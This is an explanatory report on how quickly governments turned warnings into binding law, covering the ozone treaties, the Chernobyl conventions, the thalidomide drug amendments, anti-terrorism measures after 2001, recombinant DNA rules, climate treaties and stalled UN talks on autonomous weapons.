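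Talks on a protocol opened in Geneva on 1 December 1986. The United States proposed a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95%, while the European Community would accept little more than a freeze. The American position almost collapsed because some of Reagan's officials wanted to weaken it. Newspapers reported in May 1987 that the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, favoured hats and sunglasses over a treaty. Reagan decided in June to keep pressing for deep cuts.

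Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who ran the UN Environment Programme, kept the talks moving by meeting a few key delegations in private and circulating his own drafts. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Protocol in Montreal, nine and a half months after the talks opened.

### What states agreed, and how they tightened it

The governments had argued over whether to limit each country's production or its consumption. A limit on production alone would have protected exporters such as the Europeans, who could have supplied their home market first and left importing countries short. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits both. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so nobody has to count individual refrigerators or spray cans.

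Countries that used very little of the chemicals per person could delay the cuts by ten years. Members had to stop importing them from countries outside the treaty. The Protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989, and the first limit on CFCs applied from that July.

| Chemicals | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main CFCs | Freeze from 1989, 20% cut from 1993, 50% cut from 1998 | End by 2000 | End by 1996 |
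| Halons, used in fire extinguishers | Freeze from 1992 | End by 2000 | End by 1994 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | No limit | End by 2000 | End by 1996 |
| Methyl chloroform, a solvent | No limit | End by 2005 | End by 1996 |
| HCFCs, weaker substitutes for CFCs | No limit | Reporting only | End by 2030 |

These dates are for industrialised countries, and some essential uses were exempt. In London, governments also set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. India and China had made such a fund a condition of joining. In November 2026, members agreed on $695 million for the fund to cover 2027 to 2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

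The drafters had found a way to avoid much of the ratification delay. Members can tighten the limits on a chemical already on the list by voting for an "adjustment", which binds every member, including those that voted against it, about six months after they receive formal notice. Adding new chemicals requires an amendment, which national governments must ratify. The London adjustments took effect in a little over eight months, while the London Amendment took more than two years, until 10 August 1992. The United Nations' *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone* gives 1 January 1994 as the earliest date for the Copenhagen Amendment to enter into force, provided that twenty members had ratified it by then. Fewer than twenty had, and it entered into force that June.

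The adjustment procedure is probably the ozone negotiators' most useful invention. It allowed them to sign a weak treaty in 1987 and strengthen it later. But governments must accept in advance that a vote may bind them to costs they opposed, and few military treaties would attract members on those terms.

### Did the ozone hole produce the treaty?

In the popular account, scientists found a hole in the ozone layer and governments then banned the chemicals that caused it. The dates seem to fit, since states signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after Farman's paper on the hole.

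The cause of the hole was still in dispute when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. In 1986, American researchers in Antarctica had found unusually high levels of reactive chlorine compounds, which supported the chemical explanation but didn't prove it. Measurements from a NASA aircraft flying south from Punta Arenas in Chile provided the proof in August and September 1987. They showed ozone dropping sharply wherever chlorine monoxide rose. The best-known measurements come from a flight on 16 September, the day of the signing, and scientists announced the first results two weeks later.

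Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that delegates had deliberately not considered the Antarctic ozone hole because nobody could yet explain it. As a participant, he had an interest in presenting the treaty as an act of foresight, but its terms support his account. Scientists at the EPA had calculated that emissions would have to fall by about 85% just to stop CFCs from building up in the atmosphere. The treaty's 50% cut would have allowed chlorine levels to keep rising for decades, which delegates would have been unlikely to accept if they believed chlorine had already opened a hole over Antarctica.

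The political scientist Karen Litfin disagrees with Benedick, arguing in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the hole changed what people found believable even though it played no part in the official calculations. Falling estimates of ozone loss had made delay look safe, and the hole showed that the models could badly underestimate the loss. Her argument is plausible but hard to test, because there is no record of what each delegate privately feared, and the resolution setting a 1987 target came before the hole was public.

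The hole's influence on the later agreements is much clearer. Once its cause was known, governments took less than three years to go from agreeing to halve CFCs to agreeing to end them.

### Other explanations

Replacements for spray-can propellants existed in the 1970s and made the early national bans cheap. In 1987, no company had a replacement ready for refrigeration or most solvents. Governments had DuPont's word that it could produce one in time, so the treaty was more a cause of the market for substitutes than a result of having them.

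A small number of chemical companies made nearly all of the world's CFCs. Governments could therefore monitor a few factories instead of millions of users, and one company could shift American industry's position by changing its own. But there were just as few producers in 1980, when there was no treaty, so their small number helps explain why the treaty worked but not when it came.

**American costs and benefits.** The EPA estimated that the Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country acted, the benefits would be about $1.4 trillion. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses these figures to argue that the United States joined because it stood to gain so much. The estimates run to 2165 and depend on the value assigned to each life,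 but the benefits would exceed the costs even if the cost estimate were far too low. American diplomats received their instructions in November 1986, before the main studies were finished, which weakens Sunstein's argument. The economists' figures seem to have saved an existing policy when it was disputed in 1987.

Under the protocol's trade measures, a country outside the treaty would lose its suppliers and, later, its markets for goods containing CFCs. The economist Scott Barrett argues that this removed the temptation to stay out and let others pay. His argument explains well why membership eventually became universal. It explains less about why the original signatories joined, because they had to agree on the trade rules first, although bills in Congress to restrict imports did put pressure on the Europeans.

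The Vienna Convention gave the negotiators a forum and a deadline, and three years of talks had made them familiar with one another's arguments, so they could start negotiating numerical limits almost at once. However, they had chosen a framework convention because they could not agree on limits, and they were no closer to agreement when they signed it.

Several of these conditions were already in place in the early 1980s. Four things changed between 1985 and 1987: the American government faced a court settlement, the largest American producer of CFCs wanted the same rules for everyone, demand for CFCs was growing again, and scientists could no longer say that the problem was shrinking. The other conditions then made it possible to conclude a treaty quickly.

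### Counting the delay

| Starting point | Years to signature | Years to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Molina and Rowland's paper, 28 June 1974 | 13.2 | 14.5 |
| First international talks, January 1982 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| Ozone hole paper, 16 May 1985 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Talks on the Protocol, 1 December 1986 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

The best starting point for measuring the total delay is January 1982, when governments first met to negotiate over the hazard. That gives 6.9 years, close to the 6.6 years for biological weapons. A stricter count would start with the congressional hearings of December 1974 and give 14 years, but those hearings show concern in only one country.

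The nine and a half months from December 1986 to the signing of the Montreal Protocol are a misleading measure of how long agreement took, because the same governments had already spent three years failing to agree on limits.

The Protocol at first required a freeze on CFCs at a high level. Industrialised countries did not have to stop making the main CFCs until January 1996, more than 21 years after the warning.

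### What the delay cost

Several groups of scientists have modelled what would have happened without the Protocol. In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues assumed that CFC production would have grown by 3% a year. In their model, two thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues calculated in 2015 that the Antarctic hole would have been about 40% larger by 2013.

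These studies measure the benefit of having a treaty at all, not the harm from getting it late. They probably overstate that benefit, because governments were unlikely to let the ozone disappear for eighty years without passing a law. In 2007, Guus Velders and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of timing by modelling a world in which nobody had published the 1974 warning. Emissions in the 1980s were much higher in their model than in reality. The spray-can bans and the change in shopping habits had therefore given governments some extra time to agree on a treaty.

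The remaining delay let CFCs build up in the atmosphere. The concentration of the main ones more than doubled between the 1974 paper and the Protocol's entry into force, and they break down so slowly that most of what factories released in those years stayed there. Scientists measure recovery against ozone levels in 1980. If emissions had stopped around then, the hole would probably have remained small, but no government was proposing anything so drastic.

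Ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The official 2022 assessment projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The Antarctic date is 77 years after the Protocol entered into force. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) page lists an executive summary of the next assessment, with the full report due at the end of 2026.

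A single year's hole is poor evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, as WMO (2026) reported in September, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979, with an average area of about 25 million square kilometres at its peak. The Ozone Secretariat attributes the size of the 2026 hole mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica. Newman estimates that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence of the trend in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*. They compared the pattern of recovery by season and altitude with the pattern that models predict from falling chlorine, and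 found that the two matched.

A gap in the treaty is now slowing the ozone layer's recovery. The treaty's limits exclude chemicals that factories use up in making other products, on the assumption that only 0.5% would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that this assumption was wrong. About 3.6% escapes, and this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, as Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports. At current rates, the leaks would delay recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years, to 2073. That implies recovery in 2066 without this delay, whereas the official estimate for the same regions is 2040. The study must therefore be measuring recovery differently, so the seven-year delay is more informative than the date.

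## Fast responses: Chernobyl, thalidomide, the attacks of 2001 and recombinant DNA

Governments have sometimes made law even faster than they negotiated the Montreal Protocol. They had new binding rules within about six months of the reactor accident at Chernobyl, the American scandal over the drug thalidomide and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The US government issued rules for gene-splicing experiments within two years of American biologists raising concerns about their own work, which had hurt nobody.

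After Chernobyl, thalidomide and the attacks of 2001, lawmakers could use earlier drafts written for another purpose or with less urgency, but the biologists working on recombinant DNA had no such draft.

### Chernobyl: two treaties in five months

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear power station found radioactive material on their shoes. No general treaty then required a country to warn others of a nuclear accident.

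Leaders of seven large industrial democracies called for such a treaty on 5 May, and Mikhail Gorbachev proposed an international warning system nine days later. Experts from about sixty countries started work in Vienna on 21 July and finished two drafts by 15 August. The IAEA's members adopted both at a special session on 26 September, exactly five months after the explosion.

The experts needed less than four weeks because the IAEA had worked on the subject since Three Mile Island. In 1984 it had published guidelines on emergency assistance between countries, and in 1985 on reporting accidents that cross borders. These had no legal force, and the Soviet Union did not follow the advice on reporting. But the guidelines dealt with the tedious technical questions, such as which releases are worth reporting and what a neighbouring country needs to know about them. The drafters started from this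 text and mainly had to turn recommendations into duties.

Those duties are narrow. A state must report an accident that may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident and other data needed to assess it, according to the IAEA. States may report accidents with nuclear weapons but don't have to. Under the companion treaty on assistance, members tell the IAEA what help they could offer after an accident elsewhere, according to Wikipedia's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*. Each member decides for itself whether to send any help, and neither treaty requires safer reactors.

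The drafters also avoided most of the usual wait for ratification. A state could bind itself by signature alone, and only three had to do so for a treaty to take effect. Three did on the first day, so the notification treaty entered into force on 27 October 1986 (IAEA, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986). The assistance treaty followed on 26 February 1987.

Most countries took longer to join. The United States did not ratify either treaty until September 1988, but the Soviet Union, whose silence had prompted the notification treaty, ratified it within three months. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* now lists 136 parties, including a few international organisations.

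Governments took far longer to agree on rules for preventing accidents. In 1986 most regarded a reactor's safety as the business of the country that owned it. That view weakened after 1989, when western governments got a closer look at the old Soviet-designed reactors in eastern Europe. Experts began drafting the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1992, and governments adopted it on 17 June 1994. It needed 22 ratifications, including 17 from countries with a reactor that had started up, and entered into force on 24 October 1996, ten and a half years after Chernobyl.

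Even then, the Convention on Nuclear Safety contained mostly general principles. Members must have a regulator that is separate from the promoters of nuclear power, and must report on their safety measures for other members to review. The convention has no compulsory inspections or penalties. A government can easily promise to notify other countries of an accident, but a binding safety standard might force it to rebuild or close a power station. That difference probably explains most of the ten years between the two treaties.

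### Thalidomide and a bill about drug prices

A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. By late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia had linked it to missing or shortened limbs in newborns, and the company withdrew it in Germany that November. The drug affected about 10,000 children worldwide.

Americans mostly escaped thalidomide because of Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a drug if the agency did not act within 60 days. Kelsey repeatedly found the thalidomide application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. The *Washington Post* put her story on its front page on 15 July 1962. President Kennedy signed the drug amendments on 10 October, 87 days later.

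Congress could move so quickly because Senator Estes Kefauver already had a bill. He had been holding hearings on the drug industry since December 1959, mainly about its prices, and had introduced the bill in April 1961. It would have made companies license their patents to competitors after three years and prove that their drugs worked. Kefauver wanted proof partly because he thought patients were paying high prices for useless products.

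In June 1962 the Senate Judiciary Committee removed much of what Kefauver wanted from his bill. Before the scandal, according to EBSCO, Congress had seemed ready to block reform or allow only mild changes. Kefauver then alerted the press to thalidomide to revive the bill, as the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* recounts. The scandal was therefore partly the work of a legislator who already had a bill ready. The harm in Germany had by then been public for about eight months without having the same effect in Washington.

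In the United States, Richardson-Merrell, the company seeking approval for thalidomide, had already handed out more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients in what were officially clinical trials. At least 207 of the patients were pregnant, and 17 of those later reported having babies with deformities. This was legal. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, explains that companies could freely send an experimental drug to qualified investigators if they labelled it as experimental.

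The final law dealt with that gap by giving the FDA control over trials, and it generally required patients' consent. It also ended automatic approval after 60 days. The FDA now had 180 days to decide, and companies could not sell a drug until the agency had approved it. The law included Kefauver's requirement for proof of effectiveness and rules on factories and advertising, but left out most of the measures on price competition, which had been the point of the original bill.

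The best-known part of the law, the requirement to prove that a drug is effective, had little to do with thalidomide. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, so this requirement would not have kept it off the market. Kelsey had already done that using the existing safety rules. Legislators used the scandal to pass a good rule that had previously lacked a majority.

The new requirement also left the FDA with a large backlog. According to the FDA, the law ordered it to check the effectiveness of drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962 on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 it had finished reviewing 3,443 products and found about 1,050 of them ineffective. Although Congress passed the law in three months, some ineffective drugs therefore stayed on sale for years afterwards.

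*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, an article critical of animal testing, calls the amendments "knee-jerk legislation". It objects that they entrenched animal testing even though thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the most commonly used laboratory animals. But researchers had reproduced the defects in rabbits by the end of 1962, so this is a better argument for choosing the right animals than against testing on them. It is also hard to call the rule on effectiveness hasty, because Congress had been considering it for well over a year. The provisions on trials came late, so the charge fits them better.

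Costlier trials made companies lose interest in drugs for rare diseases, because those drugs could never earn back the expense. Few people anticipated this in 1962. Congress addressed the problem with the Orphan Drug Act, which Ronald Reagan signed in January 1983.

### Resolution 1373: law for every country in 17 days

The UN Security Council met at 9.55 p.m. on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington. The Council's official record, *4385th meeting* (2001), shows that all fifteen members voted, without making speeches, for a draft they had prepared in earlier consultations. The vote gave every UN member new legal duties, and the meeting ended at 10 p.m.

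The Council could do this because UN members agree in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, and Chapter VII lets it decide on measures against threats to peace. No national parliament had to ratify the resolution. The procedure's weakness is that any of the five permanent members can veto a draft, but after the attacks none wanted to.

The verbs in Resolution 1373 matter a great deal. United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001) gives the full text:

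- The Council "decides" that states shall make it a crime to fund terrorism, freeze terrorists' money without delay, deny them safe haven and control their borders. These duties are binding.
- The Council "calls upon" states to share intelligence and join the existing treaties against terrorism. It also calls on them to report within 90 days on what they have done. This is weaker language, which urges action without ordering it.

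Much of the resolution's section on terrorist financing came from the International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism, which the General Assembly had adopted in December 1999, and in places it follows the treaty's wording closely. The treaty needed 22 states to join before it could enter into force, and only four had done so by the time of the attacks. The Council therefore imposed some of the treaty's central duties on 189 countries, 185 of which had not joined it.

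The Council left out the treaty's definition of the acts it covered. Diplomats in another UN committee had been arguing for years about what counts as terrorism, and the resolution's sponsors, who needed a quick vote, did not want to repeat that argument. Stromseth (2003), in *An Imperial Security Council*, points out that the omission in effect let each government write its own definition. A government could then describe its peaceful opponents as terrorists and claim to be carrying out a UN order. The resolution mentions human rights only in relation to the treatment of people seeking refugee status.

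Critics also objected to the Council making general law. Its earlier binding measures had dealt with particular countries or conflicts, but this one applied to every country and had no end date. *The Security Council as World Legislature* (Talmon, 2005) quotes Costa Rica's delegate, who observed that the Council had legislated for the rest of the world for the first time. Ten of the Council's fifteen members hold their seats for only two years, and most governments had no vote. This objection would be just as strong if the Council had taken a year over the text, but a longer process would at least have given other governments a chance to comment.

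By January 2003, all but 13 of the UN's 191 members had reported to the committee that monitored the resolution, according to Stromseth. The number that had joined all twelve main treaties against terrorism rose from two to twenty-four. But many governments were still writing the domestic laws they needed, and the committee had no money to help them. She warned that passing a law might not change much in practice.

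The Council later tried to correct the text. In January 2003 it declared that states must respect human rights when they act against terrorism, and in October 2004 it described the kinds of violence it meant. By then governments had been passing laws under the original resolution for three years.

### The Patriot Act

The US Congress took 45 days to pass its own law, the Patriot Act, which widened the government's powers to intercept communications, search property and obtain records, mostly by amending existing statutes. Most of this chronology comes from a speech in the Congressional Record's *USA PATRIOT Act of 2001* (2001) by Senator Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee and negotiated much of the bill.

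- **19 September:** Leahy and the attorney general, John Ashcroft, exchanged outlines of what each wanted.
- **25 September:** Ashcroft answered the committee's questions for an hour and three quarters. He had to leave before every member had asked one.
- **11 October:** The Senate passed its version by 96 votes to 1. Its leaders had skipped the stage at which a committee goes through a bill line by line.
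- **12 October:** The House set aside the bill its own Judiciary Committee had written and passed one based largely on the Senate's.
- **24 October:** The House passed the final bill, introduced the day before, by 357 votes to 66.
- **25 October:** The Senate approved it unchanged by 98 votes to 1.
- **26 October:** President Bush signed it.

Some of the Patriot Act's text was older than the attacks. In May 1995, a month after a bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City, Senator Joseph Lieberman proposed wider powers for emergency wiretaps and a definition of domestic terrorism. The Senate rejected the amendment, and Ashcroft, then a senator, voted against it. A very similar definition went into the Patriot Act. Senator Carl Levin also introduced a bill on money laundering in August 2001, and Congress used parts of it in the Act two months later.

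*The Patriot Act Wasn't Given Real Scrutiny* (History News Network, 2005), an essay by a law professor, recalls that many observers called the Act a collection of extreme proposals that Congress had repeatedly rejected. That description is hostile, and Levin's bill shows that it does not fit everything in the Act. But it raises a real problem with using old drafts in a crisis, because a legislature in a hurry may not check whether a draft was overlooked or was rejected for good reasons.

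Most members of Congress had little chance to scrutinise the Act. ProPublica's record shows that the House debated the final bill for one hour, under a procedure that suspends its normal rules. Sunlight Foundation's *Congress Had No Time to Read the USA PATRIOT Act* (2009) found that members had barely had access to the final text. Rudolph Giuliani, the mayor of New York at the time of the attacks, later said that the Act had received six weeks of intense scrutiny, which is plainly wrong for most members.

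The small group of negotiators did argue over it. Leahy describes a month of round-the-clock work and a deal on 30 September that the administration abandoned within two days. The negotiators added help for victims, rules on money laundering and some limits on the new powers. Leahy voted for the result but warned that parts of it would face difficult tests in court.

The most useful limit was an expiry date, or sunset. The House wanted some of the surveillance powers to lapse after five years, and the administration wanted no sunset. Congress settled on a little over four years but exempted several contested powers from the sunset, including searches that property owners learn about only afterwards.

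The sunset did force the US Congress to review the expiring sections in 2005, including section 215, under which investigators could get a court order for business records. Congress made most of them permanent in March 2006. Soon afterwards the government began secretly using section 215 to collect records of most Americans' telephone calls. The public learned of this in June 2013 through Edward Snowden, an intelligence contractor. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the section had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it a month later, more than 13 years after passing the Act. A sunset lets legislators correct mistakes they know about, but most did not know how the government was interpreting section 215.

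Six years earlier, after the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people, Congress had taken a year to pass an anti-terrorism law, although the Senate skipped the committee stage that time too. Congress moved about eight times faster in 2001, when it was dealing with the same kind of hazard and some of the same text. Nearly 3,000 people had died in the attacks, and many Americans expected another within weeks.

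### Recombinant DNA: rules without an accident

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms and put the result into bacteria. Some worried that a modified bacterium might escape and spread, perhaps carrying genes that cause cancer. In July 1974 a committee of scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter in *Science*, in which they asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments until someone had assessed the danger. These included any experiment that would put genes from cancer-causing viruses into bacteria.

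The letter had no legal force, but people obeyed it. Vermeer cites Berg's later account, which describes the pause as "universally observed" in university and industrial laboratories. Berg was not a neutral witness, but there is no well-known case of anyone breaking the moratorium while it lasted.

In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to end the pause. Most were scientists, including five from the Soviet Union, but the organisers also invited lawyers, officials and journalists. The participants agreed to resume most experiments under precautions that grew stricter with the risk. A dangerous experiment would need a more tightly sealed laboratory and bacteria deliberately weakened so that they could not survive outside it.

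The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biomedical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines and issued them on 23 June 1976, 23 months after Berg's letter. (Vermeer dates the American guidelines to 1975, the year of the conference.) Ozone scientists published their warning within weeks of Berg's letter, but governments took another 13 years to sign a treaty that set limits.

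A few features of the field made this possible. The people who gave the warning were also doing the experiments, so they could stop at once without asking permission. They belonged to a small profession that depended heavily on one source of money. Hardly any companies had a stake in the technology in 1975, which made rules easier to introduce, as it had with nuclear power.

But the guidelines were conditions on grants. A university that broke them could lose its NIH money, and other federal agencies attached the same conditions to their own grants. A company that took no federal money could ignore them. Genentech, the first well-known company built on the technique, opened in April 1976, two months before the guidelines came out.

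Members of Congress saw the gap and introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977, several of which would have covered private laboratories, but none became law. Universities and scientific societies lobbied against them, fearing that local officials and a new federal commission would interfere with research. The danger had also begun to seem smaller, because experiments suggested that the standard laboratory strain of bacteria would survive poorly in the human gut. Senator Edward Kennedy, who had sponsored the strongest bill, abandoned it that autumn.

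Britain closed the same gap without a new act of Parliament. Ministers used a general 1974 law on safety at work to make regulations that took effect in August 1978. The regulations required anyone planning such experiments, whether in a university or a company, to notify the authorities first.

Later events in gene editing show how much the 1974 moratorium depended on a small group of scientists who were willing to comply. In 2015 scientists called for a pause on altering human embryos in ways that children would inherit. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had done it. Vermeer notes that other researchers had known about the work and had not stopped him. China already had ministry rules against the experiment, but a court sentenced him to three years in prison only after the babies had been born.

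### What speed bought and what it cost

The short delays in these cases cover only the last stage of lawmaking. They look much less remarkable when measured from the earlier texts lawmakers used.

| Measure | Time from the event or warning | Time from an earlier text |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on early notification, entry into force | 6 months from Chernobyl | 21 months from the IAEA guidelines of 1985 |
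| Drug amendments | 87 days from the front-page story | 18 months from Kefauver's bill |
| Resolution 1373 | 17 days from the attacks | 22 months from the 1999 treaty |
| Patriot Act | 45 days from the attacks | 6.4 years from Lieberman's amendment |
| NIH guidelines | 23 months from the letter | No earlier text |

The biologists needed about 23 months to write technical rules from scratch, which seems slow only compared with measures that someone else had already drafted. Having a text ready does not guarantee speed, however, as the American emergency-planning rules after Three Mile Island showed. These cases are also famous because they were fast, so they are weak evidence of how often a good draft goes unused after a disaster.

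Lawmakers gained the chance to pass binding rules before attention moved on. Kefauver's bill was losing support in June 1962, but by October both houses had passed a stronger version with no votes against. For those few months, opposing it in public was too politically risky for the drug companies and their allies in Congress, though they had not changed their minds about regulation.

These fast responses usually left out the most contested part of the subject. Diplomats in 1986 postponed reactor safety, and American legislators in 1962 dropped Kefauver's plan to lower drug prices through competition. Congress did not pass a major law to help cheaper generic drugs reach the market until 1984, and it has never passed a general statute on recombinant DNA research in private laboratories. The UN committee that was deadlocked over the definition of terrorism in 2001 still did not agree on one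 after the Security Council bypassed it. Once the urgent measures had passed, supporters of the remaining ones had less leverage over their opponents.

Mistakes were easiest to correct where the rule had a weak legal form. The NIH substantially relaxed its guidelines in January 1979, two and a half years after issuing them, when the worst fears about escaped bacteria had not come true. It could do this by rewriting its own grant conditions. Changing a statute requires another majority, and amending a treaty requires another round of ratifications, so errors in a quickly made statute or treaty may last much longer.

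## Slow and unfinished responses: climate change and autonomous weapons

Estimating the usual delay only from concluded treaties, such as those on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and ozone, gives a biased result because it leaves out hazards that governments discussed for decades without agreeing on anything. Climate change has three treaties, but binding limits on emissions came late and covered well under half of the world's emissions. Autonomous weapons have no treaty of their own after more than twelve years of talks.

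### Climate change: from the Charney report to Kyoto

In July 1979 the meteorologist Jule Charney and eight colleagues met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, to advise the US National Academy of Sciences on how far the government could trust climate models. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The UN's climate panel still gave the same range in 2013. The Charney report also warned that the oceans could absorb heat and hide the warming for decades, so anyone who waited to see it would act too late.

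The 1979 report is the better warning date because it gave a numerical estimate of the danger, and later research has supported that estimate. President Johnson's science advisers had described the hazard in 1965, and counting from then would add 14 years to every figure below.

Climate change became a major political issue nine years later, in 1988. On 23 June, during a severe American drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee he was 99% confident that the warming trend was real. A conference in Toronto the following week called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. By the end of the year, governments had set up the UN's climate panel and the General Assembly had taken up the issue.

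Formal talks on a climate treaty opened in February 1991, and delegates adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change 15 months later, on 9 May 1992. It entered into force on 21 March 1994. Delegates moved quickly because they modelled the treaty on the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and left out binding limits, which the United States refused to accept. All members must report their emissions and have a programme for dealing with them. Industrialised countries must also adopt policies "with the aim of" returning emissions to 1990 levels, but a country that misses this aim does not breach the treaty.

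The limits came in the Kyoto Protocol, which governments adopted on 11 December 1997. Industrialised countries had to cut their combined emissions to an average of at least 5% below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. Each had its own target, such as a cut of 8% for the European Union and 7% for the United States. Developing countries, including China and India, had no limits.

| Agreement | Adopted | In force | Years from Hansen's testimony to entry into force | Main legal duty |
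|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention | May 1992 | March 1994 | 5.7 | Report emissions and have a programme to limit them |
| Kyoto Protocol | December 1997 | February 2005 | 16.7 | Industrialised countries keep within fixed limits |
| Paris Agreement | December 2015 | November 2016 | 28.4 | Set a national target every five years and report on it |

The Convention creates legal duties, so on a strict reading the delay ended in 1994, after 5.7 years. But it lacks binding limits like those in the ozone treaty, which took 6.9 years. The comparable climate treaty is Kyoto, which took 16.7 years, or about 25 counting from the Charney report, and its limits did not apply until 2008.

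### Seven years for Kyoto, eleven months for Paris

The harder of the Kyoto Protocol's two conditions for entry into force was that the industrialised countries ratifying it had to account for at least 55% of that group's 1990 emissions. The United States had produced about 36% of those emissions and Russia about 17%, so the remaining countries could reach only about 47% without them. Once either country refused to ratify, the protocol could not enter into force without the other.

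The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. Five months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that limited American emissions without new commitments from developing countries. President Clinton signed the Protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in March 2001. Governments also took until November 2001 to finish the accounting rules, which some wanted to see before they ratified. Russia held out on ratifying until November 2004, six months after the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization. The Protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005.

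Governments adopted a second round of limits in Doha in December 2012 to cover emissions from 2013 to 2020, but it did not enter into force until 31 December 2020, the last day of that period.

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015 and opened it for signature the following April. It entered into force on 4 November 2016, less than eleven months after adoption. It also needed at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55% of emissions, but this time the percentage was of global emissions. The United States accounted for about 18% and China for 20%, so the rest of the world could have passed 55% without either.

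The more important reason is that the Paris Agreement required much less. Each member must choose its own emissions target, renew it every five years, take measures towards it and report on progress, but has no legal duty to meet it. In the last hours of the conference, American lawyers found that a sentence about rich countries' targets used the binding "shall" and had it changed to "should", which let President Obama join without asking the Senate.

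Governments also hurried to bring the Paris Agreement into force before the American presidential election on 8 November 2016, because no member could leave until four years after the agreement took effect. China and the United States joined on the same day in September. The European Union joined in October without waiting for all its member states to ratify, which took the total past the required 55% of global emissions. Kyoto's supporters had also wanted to move quickly after 2001, but they could not bring the protocol into force without Russia.

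The hazard continued after both treaties took effect. The world emits over 60% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than in 1990, and its concentration in the air has risen from about 337 parts per million in the year of the Charney report to over 420. Kyoto's limits did not apply to the countries where emissions were growing fastest. Under Paris, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C, but the targets they set for themselves are too weak to achieve that. Forecasts of warming this century have fallen since 2015, though much of the drop is due to cheap solar panels and batteries. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, most recently in January 2026.

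### Autonomous weapons: talks by consensus

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. The person who switches it on may not know which target it will hit, when or where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A drone whose pilot chooses the target is not an autonomous weapon. An autonomous weapon does not have to use AI, since a simple sensor may be enough.

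Campaigners and a UN investigator raised the issue of autonomous weapons with governments in 2012 and 2013. Talks began in May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention now has 128 members, which decide everything by consensus. Any one of them can therefore stop an agreement (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

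The members held informal meetings for three years and then set up a group of governmental experts, which produced eleven non-binding principles in 2019. In 2023 they asked the group to work out the elements of a possible instrument, without saying whether it would be binding. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. That was more than twelve years after the first meeting, and the text included a definition of the weapons.

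The Convention has produced binding rules before. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before any army had used them widely. *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, Antena 3's Romanian summary of the Guardian's reporting, says the Convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in the past 30 years. That is nearly right. A 2003 protocol deals with clearing unexploded munitions after a war but does not ban any weapon.

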